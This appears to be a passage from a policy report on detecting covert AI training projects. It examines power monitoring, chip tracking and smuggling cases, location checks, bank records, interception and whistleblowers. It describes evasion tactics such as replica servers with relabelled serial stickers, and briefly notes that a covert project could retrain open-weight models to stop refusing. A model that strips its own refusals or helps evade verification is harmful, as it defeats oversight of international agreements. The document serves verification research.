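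Aluminum smelters can also draw several hundred megawatts continuously. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors visit every site with unusually high or anomalous power use, including all smelters and desalination plants, to make sure nobody has turned one into a secret data center. Inspectors could tell quickly, because racks of computers look nothing like a smelter's production line. Checking only sites with anomalous power use would be a mistake, because investigators expect a smelter to use a lot of power, and a project could take over a small part of the supply without changing the total.

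Investigators could then compare a smelter's electricity use with its aluminum output. Smelting a ton of aluminum takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so diverting 32 megawatts for a year would reduce output by about 20,000 tons. That is a large discrepancy if the production figures are genuine. If the government is involved, investigators would want to check those figures against shipments of ore and metal.

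Parshall counted the places in the United States where a covert project could hide behind a larger customer's meter, assuming that a load below a fifth of the host's total would go unnoticed. Only about 50 industrial sites could hide 32 megawatts, enough for 20,000 H100s and their cooling. These are refineries, steel mills, chip factories and similar plants, and inspectors could visit them all. Fewer than 1,000 sites could hide 3.3 megawatts, but about 235,000 could hide a 26-kilowatt cluster of 16 chips. A project that uses clusters this small would need many of them, though. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 130 of them over two years, and each one would add to the risk of discovery.

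A project with its own meter can be mistaken for a different set of electricity users. At 10 megawatts, these include paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses, as well as ordinary data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above this size worldwide, which is probably an undercount because it misses many in China and many that companies run for themselves. Above 100 kilowatts, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000. Projects of that size can also be mistaken for cold stores, which run their compressors day and night, or telephone exchanges, whose electronics never switch off.

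Koopmanschap and Barten are too pessimistic in concluding that a 100-kilowatt load has no distinctive power signature. They argue that the United States has millions of mid-sized commercial customers with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock operations, but Parshall finds that only about 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, and very few of the larger ones have a flat load. Among 796 metered buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. At that rate, about 3,700 of the roughly 492,000 buildings of this size in a model of the national building stock would have such flat loads, though the model itself contains fewer than ten.

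The true number is hard to estimate because the metered sample was mostly university and public buildings and probably included few cold stores or exchanges. But a list of several thousand buildings is far more manageable than one of several million. Investigators would need trustworthy meter records for the whole country to produce it. The ripple wouldn't shorten the list much, since even one false alarm a day on each of America's roughly 200,000 feeders would mean six million a month.

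Scher and colleagues rate electricity monitoring as very useful for checking on other countries' clusters of 10,000 H100e or more, but give it no rating for clusters of 1,000 H100e or less. Enforcing their 16-chip limit would require other evidence, such as sales records and whistleblowers, for most of the cluster sizes it covers.

### Power made on the site

A project can avoid the grid by generating its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively easy way to hide a project of any size, and warn that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power could make such sites seem ordinary.

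A site that generates its own power avoids leaving electricity records, but it leaves evidence of its fuel use. A diesel plant that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity would burn about 60,000 liters a day to supply 10 megawatts, enough to fill two large tanker trucks. At 100 megawatts it would need about 20 truckloads a day, which would be hard to miss. At 100 kilowatts, one truckload would last seven weeks, and the delivery would look normal. Generators also release the energy they don't convert into electricity as heat, so the 10-megawatt site would give off 25 megawatts of heat in all.

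Gas is easier to hide because it can arrive through an underground pipe, but the turbines still have exhaust stacks. A hydroelectric plant needs no fuel and can supply a building next door without using the public grid. In 2021, China's planning agency banned small hydro plants from supplying cryptocurrency mines by direct line.

A large factory with its own power station may be the best cover. About half of the roughly 50 American sites that could hide 32 megawatts generate their own power. Parshall argues that diverting that much would still show up in official records, because the plant would have to sell less electricity or make less of its product. That argument works well in the United States, but where the government itself is hiding the project, the officials who compile those records may be part of the deception.

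Small nuclear reactors would remove the need for fuel trucks as well. At the rated power of their servers, 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. A few reactors like those in submarines could supply that and run for years without refueling. They would still produce about three times as much heat as electricity, so the site would have to get rid of nearly 400 megawatts of heat. A naval base on the coast has seawater for cooling and an obvious reason to keep visitors out. The United States and China are among the few countries that can build these reactors.

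Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking AI chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centers. A state can generate its own electricity, but the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips has very few manufacturers.

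## Following the chips and the money

A covert project must obtain a large number of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than buildings, both because few companies make the chips and because training can be distributed across sites. A state that needs 100,000 H100s for a run could split them among 20 sites of 5,000, each much harder to find than a single large one. They argue that a government determined to cheat could easily afford this, even if it made the run 30 percent more expensive.

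Most data centers have little to do with AI, which accounted for less than 20 percent of data centers' electricity use in 2024. Inspectors who visited every large data center would have found mostly ordinary servers, some of them running classified networks that no government wants foreigners to see.

### A few suppliers at the start of the chain

An advanced AI chip depends on a handful of companies.

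| Stage | What it involves | Main companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography machines | Printing the finest circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands), the only supplier |
| Advanced logic | Making the processor itself | TSMC (Taiwan), with smaller output from Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | Making stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
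| Advanced packaging | Joining processor and memory into one unit | Mostly TSMC |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed for AI chips. Inspectors could monitor that many continuously and check the companies' figures against each other. An H100, for example, uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If a chipmaker reported making a million H100s but had bought six million stacks, it would have to explain the extra million, enough for another 200,000 chips.

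Chips become much harder to track after packaging. Manufacturers build them into servers, distributors sell the servers to cloud companies, universities and other businesses, and some of those buyers resell them. Smugglers usually get their chips at this stage.

A few buyers own most AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Investigators could account for most of the world's capacity by auditing these five American companies, but they would have much more trouble accounting for the rest.

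### Counting what is missing

A material balance for one country starts with the chips already there. Inspectors add the chips that the country makes or imports, subtract those it exports or scraps, and then subtract the chips they can locate:

Missing chips = starting stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips − located chips

For the whole world, imports and exports cancel out.

The best public data for a worldwide balance come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates total sales and divides them among the main buyers. The version available in mid-2026 assigned about 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. The other 4.5 million, or 22 percent, are listed under "Other," a category for customers too small or too obscure to list separately, so most of them are probably not hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of around a million untraced chips assumes that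 investigators would identify many of these owners.

The figure of 15.7 million chips is also less certain than it sounds, because nobody traced the chips individually. Epoch AI started from evidence that about half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips came from the largest cloud companies. It then divided that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. The data show who owns the chips but not where they are, and the total for China leaves out smuggled chips. A chip bought in Singapore and smuggled to Shenzhen would probably still count under its official buyer or "Other."

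An official balance could do far better, since inspectors would have company accounts and serial numbers. But it would have to be extremely accurate. With 20 million chips in the world, a 1 percent error is 200,000 chips, enough for 20 sites of 10,000 chips each. To rule out one such site, inspectors would have to keep the error below 0.05 percent, or below 0.005 percent for a site of 1,000 chips.

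Routine losses could easily create larger errors. If owners scrapped 5 percent of their chips each year and inspectors took their word for it, a million chips a year could drop out of the balance with no proof that they no longer worked. An agreement could close this gap by requiring owners to hand over broken chips for destruction.

Chips are easier to account for than the uranium that nuclear inspectors track. Uranium passes through a plant as gas, liquid and powder, so its measurements always contain some error, whereas chips are separate items with serial numbers. Honest owners and careful inspectors could count them exactly, so the bigger problem is deliberate deception.

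### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so the amount of smuggling is a useful test of how well current tracking works. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's, and would fill 66 sites of 10,000 H100e each.

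Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, the researchers added up the chips allegedly diverted or missing in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. They reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. They assumed investigators had detected about a quarter of all diversion, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

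The other estimate used evidence from dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters had found dozens of dealers and asked how much they sold. The researchers assumed that 38 to 150 dealers each sold roughly 200 to 12,000 chips in 2024. They added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e.

The two medians are close, which is somewhat reassuring. But both estimates rely heavily on news investigations, sometimes of the same chips, and their ranges are so wide that some overlap was likely anyway. The first estimate depends most on the detection rate, which isn't based on measurements of chip smuggling. The researchers were influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which found detection rates of 25 and 33 percent. Almost 90 percent of the alleged total also comes from two cases, involving the server manufacturer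 Super Micro Computer and the cloud company Megaspeed, so new evidence about either could change the estimate considerably.

Even the low end of the range would be enough for 29 sites of 10,000 H100e each. Today's export controls therefore couldn't enforce any of the proposed limits on training. The controls rely mainly on sellers checking their customers, and nobody routinely follows the chips after the sale. Tracking might still work under an agreement, which could require registration and regular inspections.

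However, a covert state project might be harder to detect than these smugglers, who had to find customers. The Chinese dealers were willing to talk to reporters partly because they were not breaking Chinese law. A government buying for itself would have no reason to advertise, and it could move the chips on military aircraft.

### Dummy servers

The Super Micro case shows how smugglers can fool an inspector. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a March 2026 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false documents to claim that it would use them itself. A logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. In about three weeks in the spring of 2025, the group allegedly diverted at least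 $510 million worth of servers. At Epoch AI's conversion rate for the whole scheme, $510 million is roughly 29,000 H100e, enough for almost three sites of 10,000 H100e each.

The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025. By then the real servers were in China, and the conspirators had allegedly filled a warehouse with nonworking replicas. They staged thousands of replicas during the scheme. Before a separate inspection by the Commerce Department, two conspirators used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers, then attached them to the replicas and their boxes. An inspector who only counted machines and read labels could have found the right number of servers.

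Sellers stop some suspicious orders. Prosecutors charged three more people with trying to send Nvidia servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said its checks had worked and the buyers never received chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. But a rejected buyer can try again under another company's name, so such screening works better against amateurs than against a government that can use many companies.

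### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a small example of a material balance that investigators have struggled to close. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI, it imported $4.6 billion of hardware between 2023 and November 2025, including at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia checked the company's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, leaving 50,000, or 37 percent, unaccounted for. The missing chips weren't necessarily smuggled, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

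Nvidia told Bloomberg that the rest of the chips were in warehouses it had since checked, but didn't say how many it had found there. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes later Bloomberg reporting that casts doubt on Nvidia's records. When Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through other hardware companies, its count was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

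The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, federal agents visited the company and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. Five months later, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each considerably faster than an H100. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that the company was moving chips to China. If Bessent is right, the government already had the warning it needed, and a better AI analyst would have made little difference unless officials had acted on its findings.

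On December 8, 2026, prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman. According to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026), prosecutors allege that Shao financed Megaspeed's server purchases and used companies he controlled to hide who the orders were for. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao is a fugitive, and prosecutors have yet to prove the charges at trial. Epoch AI had treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, so if the schemes overlap, its list of allegations may count some chips twice.

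### Checking a chip's location

An inspector could have exposed the replicas by switching a few of them on. A manufacturer can go further and store a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip uses its key to compute a reply, and the inspector checks the reply. A replica with a copied serial number doesn't have the key, so it can't compute the right reply.

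The same exchange can work over the internet to check where a chip is. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which servers at known locations measure how quickly the chip replies. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so

maximum distance in kilometers = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

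The main weakness is that someone could extract the key from a chip in Shenzhen and put it in a device in Singapore, which would then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on this method. They suggest that, until then, inspectors count the chips in declared data centers and install cameras to make sure none leave.

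Nvidia's fleet monitoring requirement applies a similar idea to commercial customers, whose servers must report on their chips to the company. If a group of chips stops reporting, Nvidia can ask the owner why. That could reveal a diversion within days, whereas an annual audit might take months. But other states would have to trust data from a company that makes money selling chips, and Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed doesn't inspire much confidence.

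Remote checks also can't find a chip that someone has disconnected from the internet, and can only show that it has stopped replying. A hidden tracker can sometimes show where the chip went, and US officials have placed trackers in selected shipments of AI servers. But the officials have to choose the right shipment in advance, and smugglers who repack the servers may find the tracker or throw it out with the packaging.

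### Trade records and payments

When a chip disappears, investigators can still look for the paperwork from its sale. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without the usual credentials sold the chips as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.

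C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, which at roughly $31,000 per chip is around 430 chips. These chips and the university purchases together make up less than 0.1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem, since it counted only chips named explicitly in the records. Its work is more useful for identifying smuggling routes and the companies that use them than for estimating the total.

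Company registers can also help investigators work out who controls a buyer. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's ownership through a web of companies to people who may have ties to China. Investigators can sometimes link shell companies, which do little real business, through a shared director, phone number or address. An AI analyst could look for these links across millions of records in several languages, but it couldn't identify an owner who isn't named in any of them.

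The United States tightened its export rules in November, which should produce more records. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Sales to qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt, but exporters have to report them. Smugglers may respond by moving their front companies to other countries.

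Banks have useful records too. In international trade, a buyer often pays with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller once it receives documents showing that the goods have shipped. The bank therefore sees an invoice, a description of the goods and a destination. It may also see that the company paying for the servers isn't the one receiving them, as prosecutors allege happened with Shao and Megaspeed.

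Banks or investigators could also compare a company's purchases with its ability to use them. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the Southeast Asian buyer had far too little capacity to store or use all the servers it ordered. Checking its leases and electricity contracts might have revealed this long before anyone inspected the warehouse.

A covert project also has to buy electrical transformers and cooling equipment. Hospitals and factories buy the same things, so a single order is weak evidence. An order for 10 megawatts of cooling is more suspicious if the buyer has no known factory, especially if a related company has just bought servers. Large transformers can take a year or more to arrive, so investigators might find the order before any construction is visible by satellite.

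### Lessons from money laundering

Anti-money-laundering rules already require banks to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to a government agency. An agreement could add the warning signs of covert chip purchases to these rules. Prosecutors use money-laundering law in some smuggling cases. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* describes one in which the charges include both smuggling and money laundering.

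American banks file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up, and many concern innocent transactions. An AI analyst could read them all and connect reports from different banks, if the banks and governments agreed to share them.

Paying for a covert AI project also differs from laundering money. A drug trafficker has to hide where the money came from, whereas a government's money is legal and only its purpose is secret. A bank could therefore check the source of every payment without finding anything wrong.

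Smaller projects also make less conspicuous payments. Any bank would notice a payment of $310 million for 10,000 H100s, but $500,000 for 16 of them is an ordinary business purchase. Scher and colleagues' 16-chip limit would therefore be almost impossible to enforce with bank records alone.

### Where the trail ends

A government can keep its payments out of foreign banks. A ministry could pay a state-owned manufacturer through a state-owned bank, and no outsider would see the transaction without spying. The money would be easy to hide in a budget, since $310 million is well under 1 percent of what any major power spends on its military. The government could avoid a bank record for imported chips by paying in cash, oil or weapons, but someone would still have to get the chips out of the supply chain and across a border.

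A covert project in China could get AI chips without an export license or foreign invoice, because Huawei designs them and Chinese factories make them. Outsiders could estimate the factories' maximum output from their imports of lithography machines, but would need access to the factories to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that superintelligent AI might find new ways to make advanced chips, which would bypass monitoring of the existing suppliers.

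The largest gap may be chips that a state acquired before the agreement. It could have bought them openly, with genuine invoices and no suspicious payments, and then left some out of its declaration. To notice, inspectors would have to reconstruct years of past sales. Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China alone spans 1.3 million H100e, enough for 130 sites of 10,000 H100e each. If China declared its stock now, other countries would have no good way to tell whether the declaration was complete.

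A hidden stock would lose some of its value over time. Chips break, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that new chips' computation per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so old chips become expensive to run by comparison. But chips that still work don't become slower. Ten thousand working H100s from 2024 could still perform 10^25 FLOP in a month in 2030 without their owner buying another chip.

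## Intercepted communications and the search for research teams

A state that already owns enough chips for a covert training project doesn't have to buy anything that a customs officer or bank would notice. It still needs people to install the chips, keep them running and plan the training. Those people talk to each other, to suppliers and to their families, and intelligence agencies can intercept some of what they say. They also had jobs, coauthors and home addresses before they joined the project, and a sudden change in any of these can be a clue.

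### From an intercepted call to a report

Agencies intercept far more than their staff could ever read or hear, so machines do most of the early work.

| Step | What happens | What language models can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | The agency obtains calls, messages or other traffic | Suggestions for new targets |
| Filtering | Software discards most of the material | Searching by meaning as well as by exact words |
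| Transcription | Software turns speech into text | Using context to resolve unclear words |
| Translation | Software puts the text into the analyst's language | Better handling of slang and indirect references |
| Linking identities | Software works out which phones, accounts and names belong to one person | Clues from content, such as a trip that two accounts both mention |
| Summary | Someone condenses many messages into a short account | Combining thousands of documents |
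| Ranking | Software puts the most promising items first | Judging relevance to a question in plain language |

Intelligence agencies can collect the communications of chosen targets or collect in bulk. Under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, agencies choose a foreign target and require American communications companies to hand over messages linked to that target's phone number or email address. The government estimates that it had 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In bulk collection, an agency takes everything that passes through a certain point, such as a cable, and looks for targets afterwards. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* describes a program in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for intercepting communications, recorded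 almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

Suppose people in a country that size made 300,000 calls a day, averaging three minutes each. About 1,900 people would have to listen full time to hear those 15,000 hours of speech. Once software had transcribed the calls, a language model with 100 billion parameters could read a day's transcripts in about a day on a single H100, because reading a token takes a third as much computation as training on it.

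Language models also let analysts search by meaning, whereas older filters relied mainly on exact words, names and numbers. An analyst could now ask a model to find calls in which people arrange cooling for a large building without mentioning its purpose, and the model might find one that contains none of the words in the request. In Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the intelligence scholar Amy Zegart said that AI could count the trucks on a bridge but couldn't tell what they meant. A current model can suggest what the trucks are for, although someone still has to check.

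An early mistake can carry through the whole process. If transcription software gets a town's name wrong, the translation and summary will probably repeat the error. US intelligence rules require finished reports to identify their sources. Just Security doubts that language models can meet this standard, because they sometimes invent statements and may answer the same question differently each time. Attaching the original recording to every claim in a summary would help, since an analyst who speaks the language could listen to the few calls that matter.

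Little is public about how much agencies already use language models on intercepts. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to all commercial AI models and had used AI in various forms for decades, but he didn't say which models it uses now (Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026)). The uses that officials have described to reporters involve hacking and network defense. The NSA has been testing Anthropic's Mythos model on the defenses of US military networks, and checking how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. None of this shows that the NSA relies on language models to translate or summarize intercepts, though it would be surprising if it weren't trying to.

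### What interception misses

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. The company carrying it has no key, so a court order to the company won't produce the text. When a grand jury demanded records from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could provide only the account's creation date and the date it last connected. Email and cloud backups are often easier to get, because the provider may hold the keys.

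An agency can get around encryption by breaking into the phone or computer where someone reads the message. More capable AI could directly improve this kind of collection by finding flaws in the target's software, as the NSA's reported tests of Mythos on foreign networks suggest. But a covert project would also have AI to help it find and fix those flaws.

A project can keep its most important computers off the internet. Staff can carry the data in on disks, and a training run in one building then needs no outside connection. To read anything on such a network, an agency would need a person or a device inside.

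Distributed training is more exposed because the sites have to exchange updates. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full update at two bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes. Some methods let sites exchange updates only occasionally. At one exchange an hour, each site would send less than half a gigabit per second on average, which an ordinary business fiber line can carry. An outsider who could monitor the line would see large, regular, encrypted transfers, much like a company's file backups.

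The outsider would also need access to the line that carries the messages. A ship or satellite can often pick up radio signals from outside a country, but to intercept fiber-optic traffic, an agency has to tap the cable or the equipment it connects to. Messages between two inland Chinese cities may never cross a border. Section 702 is little help because it works through American companies, which a covert Chinese team would have no reason to use.

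Storage is a smaller problem for phone calls than for internet traffic. At the compression common for mobile calls, a month of the calls in the earlier example would take up about 3 terabytes and fit on one disk. An undersea cable carrying 100 terabits per second would produce more than a million terabytes a day. An agency has to delete nearly all of that within hours or days, often before anyone knows what will matter.

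Finally, people can avoid saying anything useful. Language models are fairly good at inferring what an indirect remark refers to, but a code word agreed in advance may have no connection to its meaning. If engineers always call chips "tiles," a model might still detect the code because they never mention a bathroom or a kitchen. If they discuss the project only inside the building, an agency has no messages about it to intercept. If they suspect that someone is listening, they may plant false messages.

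### Who contacts whom

Metadata is information about a message other than its content, such as who contacted whom, when, from where and how much they sent. Encryption usually leaves much of it visible to the phone or internet company, because the company needs it to deliver the message.

Metadata can reveal a group even if an agency can't read its members' messages. For example, an analyst might see that 30 chip engineers from five companies had all begun calling the same electrical contractor. If their phones also stopped transmitting near the same valley every weekday morning, the analyst would know which area to photograph. A project could order staff to leave their phones at home, but the analyst could then notice that 30 people who used to carry their phones everywhere had all stopped doing so during working hours.

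Software has mapped contacts in this way for a long time. Language models are most useful for the next step, working out why the people in a group might know each other. They could check whether the engineers went to the same university or worship at the same temple, and then compare the calls with the contractor's payment records. But metadata can't show what the calls were about, and an ordinary factory project would produce many of the same patterns. The most complete records also belong to the suspected state's phone companies, so an outside agency would have to steal them.

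### How a research team gives itself away

Public information about researchers is easier to obtain than intercepted communications. AI researchers publish papers, speak at conferences, post their career histories online and appear on university staff lists. A covert project that recruited 200 of them would change these records in several ways.

Hiring may leave the first trace. An advertisement for engineers who can keep thousands of AI chips running would look odd from an institute with no known data center. A careful project would recruit through professors and personal contacts instead, but its recruits would still leave their old jobs. Some would describe their new employer vaguely or stop updating their online profiles. They might also stop attending conferences abroad because they were busy or because the government had taken their passports.

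Families are harder to hide. If a project is in a remote place, staff will travel there often or bring their partners and children. A small town that suddenly gains dozens of computer scientists will need more apartments and school places, and perhaps jobs for their partners. Local newspapers and school websites may mention the newcomers, even if the people writing for them don't know why the newcomers came. A project could avoid this by building near a large city, where nobody would notice another 200 families.

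Each of these changes happens to many people for ordinary reasons. If a country has 20,000 active AI researchers and 10 percent of them stop publishing every year, a covert team of 200 would be hard to pick out among the 2,000 who stop. It is more informative when many members of a group stop together. Among 20 researchers who often wrote papers together, an analyst would expect about two to stop in a year. If 15 did, they probably had a shared reason, though it could be that a private company hired them.

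This work would suit an AI analyst because it requires many small comparisons in several languages. Even matching papers to people is difficult, because thousands of Chinese researchers have names that look identical in the Latin alphabet. Software has to tell them apart by their coauthors, subjects and employers. If it mistakes two people for one, it may miss that one of them has stopped publishing.

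### Georgy Flyorov and the missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov used this kind of evidence during the Second World War to infer that secret bomb programs existed. In 1940, he and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. Physicists around the world were then studying fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, and publishing their results. Some had already worried about where this would lead. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how one group tried in the spring of 1939 to persuade others to hold back papers on chain reactions.

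Papers on the subject had disappeared from the journals by the end of 1940, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). Flyorov had joined the air force after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, but kept up with the literature in his spare time. The biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* recounts that he noticed the missing articles and concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were trying to build an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote letters to scientists and officials, including his former supervisor Igor Kurchatov and eventually Stalin.

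Flyorov's letters probably mattered less to the start of the Soviet bomb program than the popular version suggests. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) gives that version, in which he wrote to Stalin in 1942 and Stalin promptly started the program. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to him. Secret reports on British, American and German work had also begun to reach Moscow in the autumn of 1941, and on September 28, 1942, Stalin's government ordered uranium research to resume. Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science at the State Defense Committee, later recalled that Flyorov's letters were an essential factor in that decision. Kovalchuk and colleagues credit both the scientists and the intelligence.

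Flyorov was right about the Americans and British, and he worked it out without any secret information. But he couldn't learn from the missing papers where the work was, how large it was or how far it had got. German papers had disappeared too, and he also suspected a German bomb. Germany did have a uranium project, but it had stalled by 1943, and the missing papers gave him no way to distinguish it from the American and British one, which would succeed.

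The same reasoning could have misled a foreign observer of Soviet physics. Kurchatov also gave up nuclear research in 1941, and by August he was in Sevastopol, protecting warships from magnetic mines. An American who noticed that the country's leading fission researcher had gone quiet could easily have concluded that he was building a bomb, a year before the Soviet Union restarted the research.

Missing papers would be weaker evidence today. Leading AI companies keep many of their training methods secret for commercial reasons, so a researcher who stops publishing may just have taken a well-paid job at one of them. A covert project could also let its staff keep publishing on harmless subjects, or have a language model write papers in their names.

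### Informants and whistleblowers

Spies inside the American bomb program gave the Soviet Union information it couldn't get from journals. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, they reported for several years without being exposed, and their information saved Soviet scientists about a year. The first Soviet bomb copied the basic design of the American plutonium bomb.

A single insider might reveal where a covert AI project is, how many chips it uses and what its training run is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely separate ways to check compliance with an agreement, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. These three need little new technology, whereas many of the proposed chip and sensor methods still need years of research. Scher and Thiergart also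 expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and note that they could expose hidden chip production as well as hidden training.

A whistleblower program needs a safe way for people to report and some protection for them afterwards. Both are difficult to provide when the government runs the covert project and can punish relatives who stay behind. Large rewards may help, but they also attract invented stories. Interviews under an agreement would let inspectors ask several employees the same questions separately. An AI system could then compare hundreds of transcripts and flag contradictions, such as two engineers giving different dates for the same delivery. It couldn't tell whether a contradiction came from a lie or a bad memory.

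Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing is, because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If AI systems write the code, monitor the training run and fix most problems, a project may need far fewer engineers who understand what it is doing.

Having a smaller team could make a leak much less likely. If each person who knows the secret has a 1 percent chance of telling an outsider in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is 87 percent with 200 people and 18 percent with 20. A project that needs only 20 people can also choose them more carefully. If that lowers each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of a leak falls to 2 percent. These probabilities are invented, but any realistic ones would also favor the smaller team. A smaller team would also leave fewer traces in hiring and publication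 records.

AI systems can't yet pour concrete or connect a substation, so builders, electricians and guards would still see the site. Most of them would have no reason to doubt a cover story about a weather center or a bank's computers. They could still tell an investigator how much cooling they had installed, which is useful to someone already suspicious. Investigators might learn more from contractors than from the few scientists in charge.

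As another safeguard, Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for systems like those of 2024 with a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more advanced ones. A covert project could also train a model with public weights to stop refusing. The safeguard would work best if the strongest models were available only through companies that controlled how people used them.

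### The objection to mass interception

A search like this would expose the messages of many innocent people. AI research is international, so an agency that targeted Chinese researchers would also collect messages from their American coauthors and former students. American agencies call this incidental collection. The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it collects this way.

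US law sets some limits. Under Section 702, agencies may target only people they reasonably believe to be abroad and who are not "US persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents). A special court approves the general procedures each year but doesn't decide on individual targets. The law defines foreign intelligence to include information about national defense and foreign affairs, so evidence of cheating on an AI agreement would very likely qualify. Bulk collection overseas falls under Executive Order 12333, and no court supervises it.

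Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection can continue under existing court orders until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). If Congress doesn't renew Section 702, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). A professor who had merely stopped publishing would be unlikely to meet that standard, so intercepting communications would be much less useful for broad searches.

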